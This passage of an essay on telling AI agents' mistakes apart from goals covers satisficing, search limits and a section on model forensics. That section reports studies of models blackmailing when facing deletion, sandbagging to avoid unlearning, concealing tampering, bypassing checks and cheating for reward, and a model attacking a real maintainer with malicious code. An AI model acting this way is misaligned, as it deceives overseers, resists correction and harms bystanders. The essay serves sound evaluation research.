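The investigator next converts all prices to dollars and reruns each order 30 times. For each of the 25 orders that had euro quotes, the agent now buys from B, the cheaper supplier, in at least 28 of the 30 runs. For each of the other 15, where the prices were already in dollars, it still chooses A in at least 27.

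The 25 errors might still have come from a preference for A if the agent misread euro quotes only when this helped A. To check, the investigator takes large orders on which B costs $100 more and puts B's price in euros. The agent now buys from B on nearly all of them, so it misreads euros whichever supplier benefits. The company can prevent these errors by converting prices before the agent sees them.

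Everitt and colleagues' formula gives a reassuring result for the original 500 large-gap orders. Choosing at random would waste an average of $50 per order, and the agent wasted $10. If the currency mistake made 25 errors unavoidable and the agent could have avoided the rest, it would have wasted $5 per order had it fully used its skills.

GD = (50 − 10) / (50 − 5) ≈ 0.89

But this score is an average over all the orders and does not show which supplier gains from the errors. A gains on all 15 unexplained orders. The agent can work out both totals on these orders when that is its only task, but the investigator does not yet know whether the agent reads B's quote when it is buying.

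## Testing whether the agent stopped too soon

The purchasing agent may be overpaying supplier A on the remaining 15 orders because it stops before reading B's quote. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer may have all the skill it needs, and it will repeat its errors as long as it sees the offers in the same order.

### A threshold, a search order and a stopping rule

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* illustrates this kind of choice with someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. The seller has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next, and takes the first one that is high enough. Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both were satisfactory. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at once.

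Satisficing also saves effort. Simon roughly estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. In the two positions he tried, looking only for a clearly winning line meant examining fewer than 100.

The purchasing agent could follow the same procedure. Its threshold would be the budget stated in the order, and its search order would be the sequence in which it opens the quotes. It would stop at the first price within the budget, or take the cheapest quote if none qualified.

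Suppose the budget is $1,500, A quotes $1,450 and B quotes $1,350. The agent buys from whichever supplier it opens first. If the budget falls to $1,400, only B qualifies, so the agent buys from B in either case. It therefore picks the dearer supplier only if it opens that quote first and the price is within the budget:

P(error) = P(dearer quote opened first) × [1 if the dearer price is within the budget, otherwise 0]

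This formula does not include the size of the price gap. In the Boltzmann model, every extra dollar in the gap makes an error less likely, and the budget has no effect. The table compares the two models when the budget is $1,500 and the cheaper quote is $1,350. The satisficing agent opens a random quote first, and the Boltzmann agent has the β of 0.085 fitted to the small-gap orders.

| Dearer quote | Price gap | Error rate, satisficing | Error rate, Boltzmann |
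|---|---|---|---|
| $1,360 | $10 | 50% | 30% |
| $1,400 | $50 | 50% | 1.4% |
| $1,450 | $100 | 50% | 0.02% |
| $1,510 | $160 | 0% | under 0.001% |

An investigator who lowers the budget should set it between the two prices, so that only the cheaper option is within it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* points out that satisficing is equivalent to optimising when only the best option meets the threshold. If no option meets it, the simulated agents in that paper never settle on one.

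In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically worse than optimising under risk, where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they are not. An agent with only two quotes to compare has little reason to stop after reading one.

### Recording the search

Final choices alone cannot show that an agent satisfices. If its search order can change from one decision to the next, any choice is consistent with satisficing, because the agent may have found every option acceptable and taken the first it saw. If the order never changes, the agent chooses like an optimiser with a fixed ranking. For example, an agent that always opened A's quote first would choose like one that preferred A, as long as A's price was within the budget.

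A record of what the agent looked at, such as its log of tool calls, is more informative. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions for such a record. The chosen option should be the last one examined, unless the searcher examined everything. The searcher should also become less likely to continue as the best option found so far improves.

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, collected a similar record from students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as three or seven additions and subtractions, and each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. Students could change their selection at any time. The researchers paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to always select the best option they had found so far.

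Most students moved from lower to higher sums and stopped once they found one above a certain level. That level was about $15.50 with 40 simple options and about $6.40 with ten complicated ones. This rule matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. Students who found a high sum early also finished early, so they were not simply stopping after a fixed time.

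Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which the students looked at every option but made arithmetic errors. It predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complicated options 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. The students also switched to worse options less often than such large errors would have caused.

The level at which a searcher should stop depends on the cost of looking. If examining another option costs *c*, and its value *z* is still unknown, the searcher should stop at the level *u* where the expected improvement equals the cost:

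E[max(z − u, 0)] = c

The number of options left does not affect this level, but the students set higher levels when there were more options. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in everyday life.

The students also searched in different orders. About half worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and these students did worse when the best option was further down. In a separate experiment, students tended to examine simple sums before complicated ones. An investigator therefore should not assume that an agent reads quotes in the order the page lists them.

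### Costly attention can look like noise

An agent can also look at every option without studying any of them closely. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, analyse someone who can learn what each option is worth but has to pay for the information. The cost is proportional to how much uncertainty the information removes. If this person decides optimally what to find out, the probability of choosing option *i* is

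P(i) = exp[(v_i + α_i) / λ] / Σ_j exp[(v_j + α_j) / λ]

Here *v* is the option's true payoff, λ is the unit cost of information, and α measures how promising the option seemed beforehand. If all the options seemed equally promising, the α terms cancel, leaving the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. A log that fits the Boltzmann model may therefore come from an agent conserving attention, and the shape of the curve is not enough to identify the cause.

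The α terms also suggest another possible explanation for *w*, the apparent taste for supplier A. In this model, α_i equals λ times the logarithm of how often the agent chooses option *i* overall. If an agent with a β of 0.085 chose A on 60% of its orders, it would act as if A were worth an extra ln(0.6/0.4)/0.085, or about $4.80. The agent might not care which supplier gets the order, but expect A to be cheaper and find this hard to check.

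The two models do differ when the set of options changes. A supplier that lists itself twice gains orders in the Boltzmann model, but a rationally inattentive agent that knows the two listings are identical ignores the duplicate. Adding an option can also make the rationally inattentive agent more likely to choose an existing one, because the new option changes which information is worth gathering. This cannot happen if the agent only adds random noise to fixed payoffs.

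### Inferring how far an agent searched

The Boltzmann formula ignores how hard it is to work out an action's value. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that navigates a maze and prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. An observer who ignored this difficulty might conclude that the agent's preference had changed.

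Jacob and colleagues assume that the agent has a hidden budget *b*, the number of steps of search it carries out before acting. The observer does not know the budget, so the model averages over the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ_b P(b) × P(action | goal, b)

The observer estimates the goal and the distribution of budgets together. This is quick if the agent's search method can stop after any step, because calculating the result of a 20-step search also gives the results of all the shorter ones.

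To test the method, the researchers simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. It also recovered their budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted Boltzmann parameter did not differ significantly between agents. This test favoured the budget model because the simulated agents searched exactly as that model assumes. On data from people describing colours and playing chess, the budget model matched or outperformed the Boltzmann model, and the estimated budgets correlated with skill.

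### How many steps ahead language models think

In games, researchers often describe limited computation by the number of steps a player thinks ahead. A level-0 player does not consider the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

An investigator can infer an agent's reasoning level from its move only if each level leads to a different move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows how this can fail when two players divide a pool of items. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player claims what the level-1 player would leave, which is the same items the level-0 player claims.

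Zhang and Sarkar designed games that avoid this problem. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent also gets a bonus of 24, and the bonus is 8 for asking exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70. The best reply is 68, which earns 92, the best reply to that is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, with five players in a ring, the correct moves are 20, 17, 14, 11 and 18, so a model cannot succeed by subtracting the same number each time.

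The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents from level 0 to level 9. They either described the opponent's level to the model or let the model look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. The figures for the condition with past moves come from the most predictable opponents.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Past moves shown |
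|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claiming shares of 20 | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet had the lowest accuracy in every game when the researchers described the opponent. Above level 4, it usually stopped one step short. It worked out each reply correctly but carried out the wrong number of them, and it was within one step of the correct level in 91% to 100% of trials. When past moves came from a level-0 opponent, models typically made the opposite mistake and went several steps too far, even though they had identified the opponent's move correctly.

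These figures measure what models can do when the task calls for a particular depth. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) measured how models choose without a description of the opponent. They gave four downloadable models 144 games in which each player has two options. The fitted depth was near level 1 for people, two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model. It was 2.07 for GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers. Ferraz and colleagues caution that the higher figure describes GPT-OSS's choices and does not prove that it reasoned more deeply.

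Limited computation can also look like generosity. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round game in groups of four. Each token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed. People start by contributing about half of their tokens and gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and did not drop even when the prompt identified the last round. Teo concludes that the models recalled a general pattern for this type of game without working through the rounds, though a preference for cooperation could produce the same contributions.

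### Search agents that stop at the deadline

Agents do not always stop too soon. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and up to eight actions to answer questions that required combining two facts. In some runs, the researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. They replaced every result, all results from the third onwards, or only the first one to three. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question could not influence the original run.

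The agents recognised 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results as useless but rarely acted on this. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284, because it often already knew the answer.

To find out what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared two groups of runs that had reached the same step. In the first group, every result so far had been useless, while in the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that stops because useless results are accumulating should answer more often in the first group. The four openly available models tested this way answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that group. When the software forced the agent to answer after five useless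 results in a row, it answered 33 to 37 points more often in the first group, as expected.

Telling the smaller models (7 to 8 billion parameters) about the eight-action limit mainly moved their answers to the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, the answers moved to the sixteenth action. The agents made about twice as many searches with a failing tool and were no more successful. Stating a price for each search did not change this pattern. These agents stopped when they ran out of actions, unlike Caplin and colleagues' students, who stopped when they had found something good enough.

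Some changes did make agents stop early, but not because of the evidence. When told it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. When the tool was failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory 11% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 97% of the time with it on. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent whose stopping depended partly on the evidence, and it still often searched until it reached its limit.

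### Changing the threshold, the reasoning and the stakes

The investigator can now vary the threshold, the amount of reasoning and the money at stake, and see which changes remove the error. The table covers the case where A is the more expensive supplier, its price is within the original budget and the agent normally opens A's quote first.

| Change | Agent that takes the first acceptable quote | Agent that runs out of reasoning while comparing | Agent that wants A to get the order |
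|---|---|---|---|
| Budget lowered to between the two prices | Buys from B | Probably buys from B, since A is over budget | Buys from B if it respects the budget |
| B's quote opened first | Buys from B | May still make errors | Still buys from A |
| More reasoning | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |
| More money at stake | Opens both quotes if it was saving effort | Little change unless it reasons for longer | Gives up A once the cost exceeds what it values |

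All three agents may respond to a lower budget in the same way, so to tell the explanations apart, the investigator also has to check which quotes the agent opens and reverse the order in which they appear.

If a deviation shrinks when the agent reasons for longer, limited computation is a likely cause. For example, accuracy improved when Hägele and colleagues raised models' reasoning budgets. If the deviation persists or grows, something else is probably the cause, though not necessarily a goal. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models that are now at least a year old, and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped weaker strategic reasoners but could distract stronger ones. More reasoning can also change how an agent approaches a task, as it did when Qwen3-32B began to answer from memory.

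An agent given a larger reasoning budget may not use it, so the investigator should check how much the agent wrote and how many quotes it opened. Some newer models set how much they reason, so the investigator may have to ask for more reasoning in the prompt, which could also change what the agent believes about the task.

The stopping formula helps with choosing the stakes. On the large-gap orders, B is equally likely to be $100 cheaper or $100 dearer than A, so the agent can expect to save ½ × $100, or $50, by opening B's quote. An agent that weighs effort against savings would skip the quote only if it judged that the effort of opening it outweighed $50. If the gap were $1,000, the expected saving would be $500, and more agents should look. However, a larger gap would also lead an agent with a mild preference for A to choose B when B is cheaper, so the number of quotes opened is more informative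 here than the final choice.

### A learned dislike of effort

Suppose training penalised long answers and the agent learned to avoid work. It could open another quote but tends not to, so it doesn't lack the ability. Whether avoiding work is one of its goals depends on how far the tendency extends.

If the agent stops early only when reading quotes, it probably has a narrow habit. If it steers towards less work in many situations, even when this lowers its score, then saving effort is a goal in the sense used here. Such an agent might skip checks in unrelated tasks, choose whichever supplier has the shorter order form, or take an extra step now to avoid several later. The investigator could also offer a tool that opens both quotes in one step. If the agent was only avoiding the extra step, it should then compare the prices.

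The company may also want the agent to save effort. If it pays for the agent's computing time, the agent's score should subtract that cost, and some apparent deviations will disappear. On the large-gap orders, skipping one more file would be justified only if opening it cost over $50, so computing costs cannot justify the purchasing agent's choices there. An agent with a general goal of saving effort will favour whichever supplier takes the least work to choose, whether or not that is A.

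### Lowering the purchasing agent's budget

For five of the 15 remaining orders, the page only links to the suppliers' quotes. The agent opens them with a tool that lists the files alphabetically, so A's still came first after the investigator swapped the suppliers on the page. In the logs, the agent opens A's file, sees that the price is within the stated budget and buys without opening B's.

The investigator lowers the budget on these five orders to a figure between A's price and B's, then runs each order 30 times. In at least 28 runs of each order, the agent goes on to open B's quote and buy from B. An agent that wanted to favour A might also have done this, because A's price no longer fits the budget. The investigator then restores the original budget and renames the files so that B's comes first. The agent buys from B without opening A's file, whereas an agent that wanted to give A the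 order would have kept looking.

The agent's habit of taking the first quote favoured A because A came first alphabetically. On similar orders where B was more expensive, A was the right choice, so the log showed no errors. The company can prevent the five errors by requiring the agent to open every quote before it buys.

On the other ten orders, the agent opens both quotes in nearly every run and still pays A $100 more. Giving it more time to reason makes no difference.

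## Testing for a goal by changing the situation

Noise, layout, the currency mistake and early stopping do not explain the last ten orders on which the purchasing agent overpays supplier A. Ruling them out makes a goal more likely but does not establish one, because the agent may be making some other mistake that nobody has thought to test.

If an agent departs from its incentives to pursue an outcome, it should switch options when the investigator attaches that outcome to a different one, whatever the options are called. It should keep deviating even when it has the facts and skills it needs to earn a higher score. It should stop when none of the options offers the outcome, or when all of them do, because it then gains nothing by giving up score. It should also stop when it would have to give up enough score, unless it values the outcome without limit.

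A mistake can match some of these predictions. The purchasing agent began to overpay B when the investigator put B's prices in euros, and stopped when every price was in dollars. An agent that preferred euro invoices would have done the same. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator could leave the invoices in euros and add the correct dollar totals. The overpayments would then stop if the agent had been misreading the prices, but continue if it preferred euro invoices.

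### Reading, editing and cross-checking

Researchers call this kind of follow-up investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies it to six tasks in which models did something concerning. The investigators read a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so they check whether independent experiments support the same explanation.

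The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The essay lists ten alarming cases for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction explains most of the blackmail, but not the remaining 18%.

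Bayes' rule shows why the experiments should be independent. Let L be how many times likelier a test result is if the agent has the suspected goal than if it does not. Independent results multiply:

odds after the tests = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose the odds of a goal start at 1 to 20 and each of three tests has an L of 4. The odds become 64 to 20, a probability of 76%. But if the same flaw produced all three results, they may be worth no more than one test, which would make the odds 4 to 20, a probability of 17%.

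Changing one feature of the situation at a time helps to show which feature matters. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with seven downloadable models in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, and also checked that the models could do each task properly under ordinary conditions. In one task, the models had to file accurate records from a set of facts. A hint that the organisation reported such matters differently raised the average rate of distorted records from 1.2% to 24.8%. In another, the models had a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. In 18 of 21 comparisons, they used the risky tool more when the normal one failed permanently than when it was temporarily unavailable.

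Raising the stakes had mixed effects. If the models had broken the rules to obtain what was at stake, we would expect higher stakes to have a more consistent effect. The results fit better with the explanation that the models pick up cues about what is acceptable and finish the task by whatever route remains open.

### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

In the funding-pitch experiment from the first section, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the main client's surveillance work in 65% of runs. To check that the surveillance triggered the disclosures, Aditya and Gerson first replaced it with harmless content. The model then never blew the whistle.

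They then removed possible motives one by one. Removing the risk to investors cut the rate to 54%, much less than removing the ethically troubling content, which cut it to 35%. Telling the model that disclosure would seriously damage the company made almost no difference (64%), so protecting the company was probably not a motive.

Some influences could be detected only after others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59% in the original task, which could be chance. In a version without several of the other motives, the move lowered it from 18% to 13%. When the researchers also removed a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business, the move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who had tested the country only in the original task would have wrongly dismissed its influence.

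Such interactions take many runs to establish. The country effect was 16 percentage points in the last version and 5 in the one before, a difference of 11. With 100 runs of each of the four conditions, chance alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 7 points. An investigator would need about 290 runs of each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points.

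Changing who received the email narrowed down what the model was trying to achieve.

| Recipient | Runs in which Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| A company considering a takeover | 56% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A licence regulator | 23% |
| Readers of an internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

The model was most likely to disclose the surveillance to people about to make a financial decision. If its goal had been to expose the surveillance, it should have been keen to tell the reporter and the regulator, who could publicise it or act on it. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was protecting recipients from acting on incomplete information, though ethical concerns about the surveillance were still the largest single influence. Saying that the model had an ethical goal would have been a poor summary, because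 readers would have expected it to tell different people.

### DeepSeek R1 and its supposed earlier self

Another of their experiments uncovered an unexpected motive. A model took an easy mathematics test and found a note supposedly written by an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy had replaced the original questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The model then had to report whether it had noticed anything suspicious.

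DeepSeek R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs. Its reasoning often returned to the idea that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently, although an objection to the weapons was also an obvious explanation. When Aditya and Gerson instead attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer who had the same reason, R1 concealed it in only 7.4% of runs. The rate for other models fell by half at most.

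The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that R1 did not consider the note part of what it had to report, but when the note said that the copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed this in only one of 86 runs. The second was that R1 trusted a note from a copy of itself more than one from a developer, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates, 12.2% when a copy wrote it and 16.6% when the developer did.

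They also intervened in R1's reasoning. Whenever it wrote a sentence about the earlier copy, they discarded that sentence and sampled another, which lowered the rate of concealment from 46.9% to 33.0%. These sentences therefore contributed to the deception, but removing them had a much smaller effect than changing the note's author. R1 had still read who wrote the note, which may have influenced it without appearing in its reasoning.

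The pattern also appeared when the copy gave other reasons for tampering, such as preventing surveillance, so it was not specific to weapons. But R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the note lacked its closing line, "I hope you understand why I did this." R1 probably tended to act consistently with its past self, but this tendency depended on encouragement like that line.

### Shortcuts and what honesty costs

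*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, another model from K2.5's developer, took shortcuts. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. But the library already contained many errors, and the check blocked the save until someone fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

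The model took fewer shortcuts when there was less to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. A model that lacked the skill for long repairs might show the same trend. When asked what someone else should do in this situation, the model never said that the errors could stay. It should sometimes have said this if it had misunderstood the task, so it knew what the task required. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a genuine disposition towards less effort.

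It is harder to establish whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. The researchers let it choose how broadly a reviewer would examine its work. A model hiding a shortcut should prefer a narrow review that would miss it, but K2 Thinking did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. This is only weak evidence that the model didn't know, because it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it.

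Chance also affects whether a model cheats. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tasks, a model had to find a secret number by asking a program whether its guesses were too high or too low. The program's answers were wrong 30% of the time, and its code revealed which file held the number. K2 Thinking cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of runs, and the more capable K2.5 did so in 6%. When the answers were always correct, K2 Thinking still cheated in 8.1% of runs. When the researchers had it continue from two different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65.3% of runs after one and 37.7% after the other, so what a model happens to write early in a run can strongly affect whether it shows a tendency.

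Gerson and Aditya measured how much score models would give up to avoid cheating. The models played a version of noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against a strong opponent. A win earned 10 points, and a loss or draw cost 1. A model could tamper with the game to win, or buy a hint for the best next move at a price of *c* points. Buying one hint and winning therefore earned

10 − c

while cheating earned the full 10. An agent that cared only about points and could cheat safely would never buy a hint. Each hint is a deviation, and its price tells us how much the agent is giving up to avoid cheating.

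GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro often bought hints when each hint took few points off their score, and cheated more as the deduction grew. At 11 points, a win with one hint leaves a player at −1, no better off than losing, and these models almost never bought one. They acted as if honest play had some limited value to them. Of the three, GPT-5 was the most willing to give up points for a hint, and Gemini 3 Pro the least. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-OSS models often bought the hint even at 11 points. Their honesty is weaker evidence of a goal because it did not change with the size of the deduction.

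*Model Incrimination* draws the same contrast. It describes reward hacking (cheating to raise one's score) as strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. "Strategic" here means only that the cheating depends on what the model stands to gain or lose, which does not establish that the model has a lasting plan to deceive its developers. The hint experiment used only 20 runs at each price, so its trends are more reliable than the result at any one price.

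Gerson and Aditya could not read the full reasoning of these models, but they could restart a run from any action. They measured an action's influence by comparing how often runs led to cheating when they restarted just after it and just before it:

influence of action i = P(cheat | actions up to i) − P(cheat | actions up to i − 1)

In the four o3 runs examined this way, the turning point came when the model either tried to inspect the opponent's code or went straight to the practice game. Trying to inspect the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and gave o3 no useful information. An investigator who saw only the cheating might have looked for its cause in the final moves, but the cause came several actions earlier.

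### Was o3 confused?

Aditya and Gerson tested whether models would do badly on purpose. In their version of the task, a model read documentation about an arithmetic test and then took the test. The documentation said that if the model scored above 50%, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the documentation attached the same consequences to a score below 50%, R1 scored below 50% in only about 1% of runs, so the questions were not too hard for it.

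R1's reasoning was full of confusion about what the user wanted, which may explain this apparent self-preservation. The prompt opened by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1 sometimes inferred that it was supposed to score low so that they could deploy it.

The researchers made the user's wishes clearer in two ways, without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they dropped the opening line, marked the passage about consequences as a comment for developers and lengthened the documentation. In the other, they moved the passage into a log of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but that the model was not meant to see it. With these changes, R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's to zero. Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion explained nearly all the underperformance in both models, though they were less confident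 about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

A researcher who had worked on an earlier, larger set of tests of o3 disagreed. In those tests, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not when it threatened something else, such as the developers' jobs. A merely confused model should have misread those other threats too. Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the opening line about deployment conflicts only with threats to deployment, so only those threats would cause confusion. The researcher then produced results from prompts without that line. In many of them, o3 still underperformed when its deployment or knowledge was at risk, but did not underperform significantly under the other threats. Their side accepted that this answered the objection.

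The critic also argued that some combination of edits can make almost any misbehaviour disappear, even in a model trained to misbehave, so a rate of zero proves little. The response was that the researchers had developed both edits on R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment. This is a good defence against the charge that they had searched for an edit that worked, but it does not rule out side effects. The model could tell from the note in the log that the developers did not want it to consider the threshold, and if it wanted to be deployed, it might have deferred to that wish.

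By the end, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. The critic claimed only that a desire to avoid the consequences explained some of o3's underperformance. Aditya and Gerson's side withdrew the statement that confusion fully explained the underperformance. They agreed it was plausible that o3 had some desire to be deployed, but did not think the evidence for this was strong.

Both sets of results would make sense if o3 underperforms only when a high score threatens it and the user's wishes are also unclear. Either removing the threat or clarifying the wishes would then stop the behaviour, so each experiment would appear to have found the whole cause. To test this, an investigator would have to try all four combinations of threat or no threat and clear or unclear wishes. The critic's results are good evidence that the threat matters in at least some versions of the task, but they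 do not measure how much of the behaviour would remain if o3 could not misunderstand what the user wanted.

### Edits that change more than intended

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and similar behaviour in models need stronger evidence, partly because weak causal experiments lead researchers to read too much into what models do. The editing method is easy to use but hard to use well, because an edit can fail to remove its target completely or can change something else too.

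Aditya and Gerson tried to remove the ethical problem from the funding task by changing surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles. They also had Kimi K2.5 give a reason whenever it updated the email, which provided a partial check on the edit. Human rights no longer appeared in these reasons, as intended, but other ethical concerns still appeared in 26% of them, down from 84%. The edit had weakened the ethical motive without removing it, so the test may understate how much ethics mattered.

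Another edit had an unexplained effect. In a variant where the surveillance helped to relocate people for building projects, a general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%. A more detailed assessment that cited specific laws cut it only to 46%. If these edits changed only belief in the project's legality, we would expect the detailed assessment to reduce disclosure at least as much.

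Changing the situation can also make an agent think it is being watched. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which K2 Thinking had to improve a general prompt for solving mathematics problems, but often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down, after each turn, whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgement. But the requirement may also have led the model to expect that someone would check its work, and a model that was cheating deliberately might have stopped for that reason. A useful control would be to ask for an equally long note about something irrelevant.

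### How far to trust a model's reasons

Written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses. Without reading it, the researchers would probably not have thought to change who wrote R1's note. Written reasoning is less reliable for judging which motive matters most. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of removing any other single motive. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it put human rights first, which matched the experiments better.

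A model may also judge its own actions more leniently. After K2 Thinking had read the file with the secret number, it called reading the file a legitimate solution about 80% of the time, but it never did so when the researchers asked about the same action in the third person.

An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's judgements can differ from its behaviour. During a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, it described the people it was attacking as simulated.

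Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this false belief explained the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and was not part of the task. But it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 additions, so a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation.

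When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. The drop suggests that it was probably trying to complete its task by any means that nobody had expressly forbidden, and gave little weight to evidence of harm. If it had wanted to hurt the maintainer, the prohibition would probably have made less difference.

The researchers also identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in Mythos 5's reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Careless reasoning would probably produce some errors in the other direction, so the pattern suggests that the model was reasoning towards a conclusion that let it continue.

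Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the pattern was clear for only three models, including Mythos 5. Anthropic, which develops Mythos, investigated the behaviour and found no single root cause. It also reported that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

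Training could also make written reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model both for taking shortcuts and for writing about them in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would then overestimate how much the model had improved. A motive mentioned in the reasoning is therefore worth following up, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the motive is absent.

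### Models that suspect a test

A model that believes it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. The second is more worrying, because a model that does not know what the investigator is looking for has no clear way to fake it.

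In the funding task, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance at nearly the same rate whether or not it mentioned a possible test. This is reassuring, but a model might suspect a test without mentioning it, and runs in which it does mention one may differ in other ways.

Even this comparison becomes impractical if a model nearly always suspects a test. If it mentioned the possibility in 96% of runs, for example, 100 runs would include only about four in which it didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the July incident because it so often recognised that its surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in their experiment, but they think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often.

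Suspecting a test can make a model misbehave more or less. Some Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and took it deliberately, apparently because they thought the test called for it. When Qi and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated, false records and use of the risky tool tended to fall, though only weakly. But the models' accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects also tended to fall compared with harmless ones, which counted as misbehaviour in that task.

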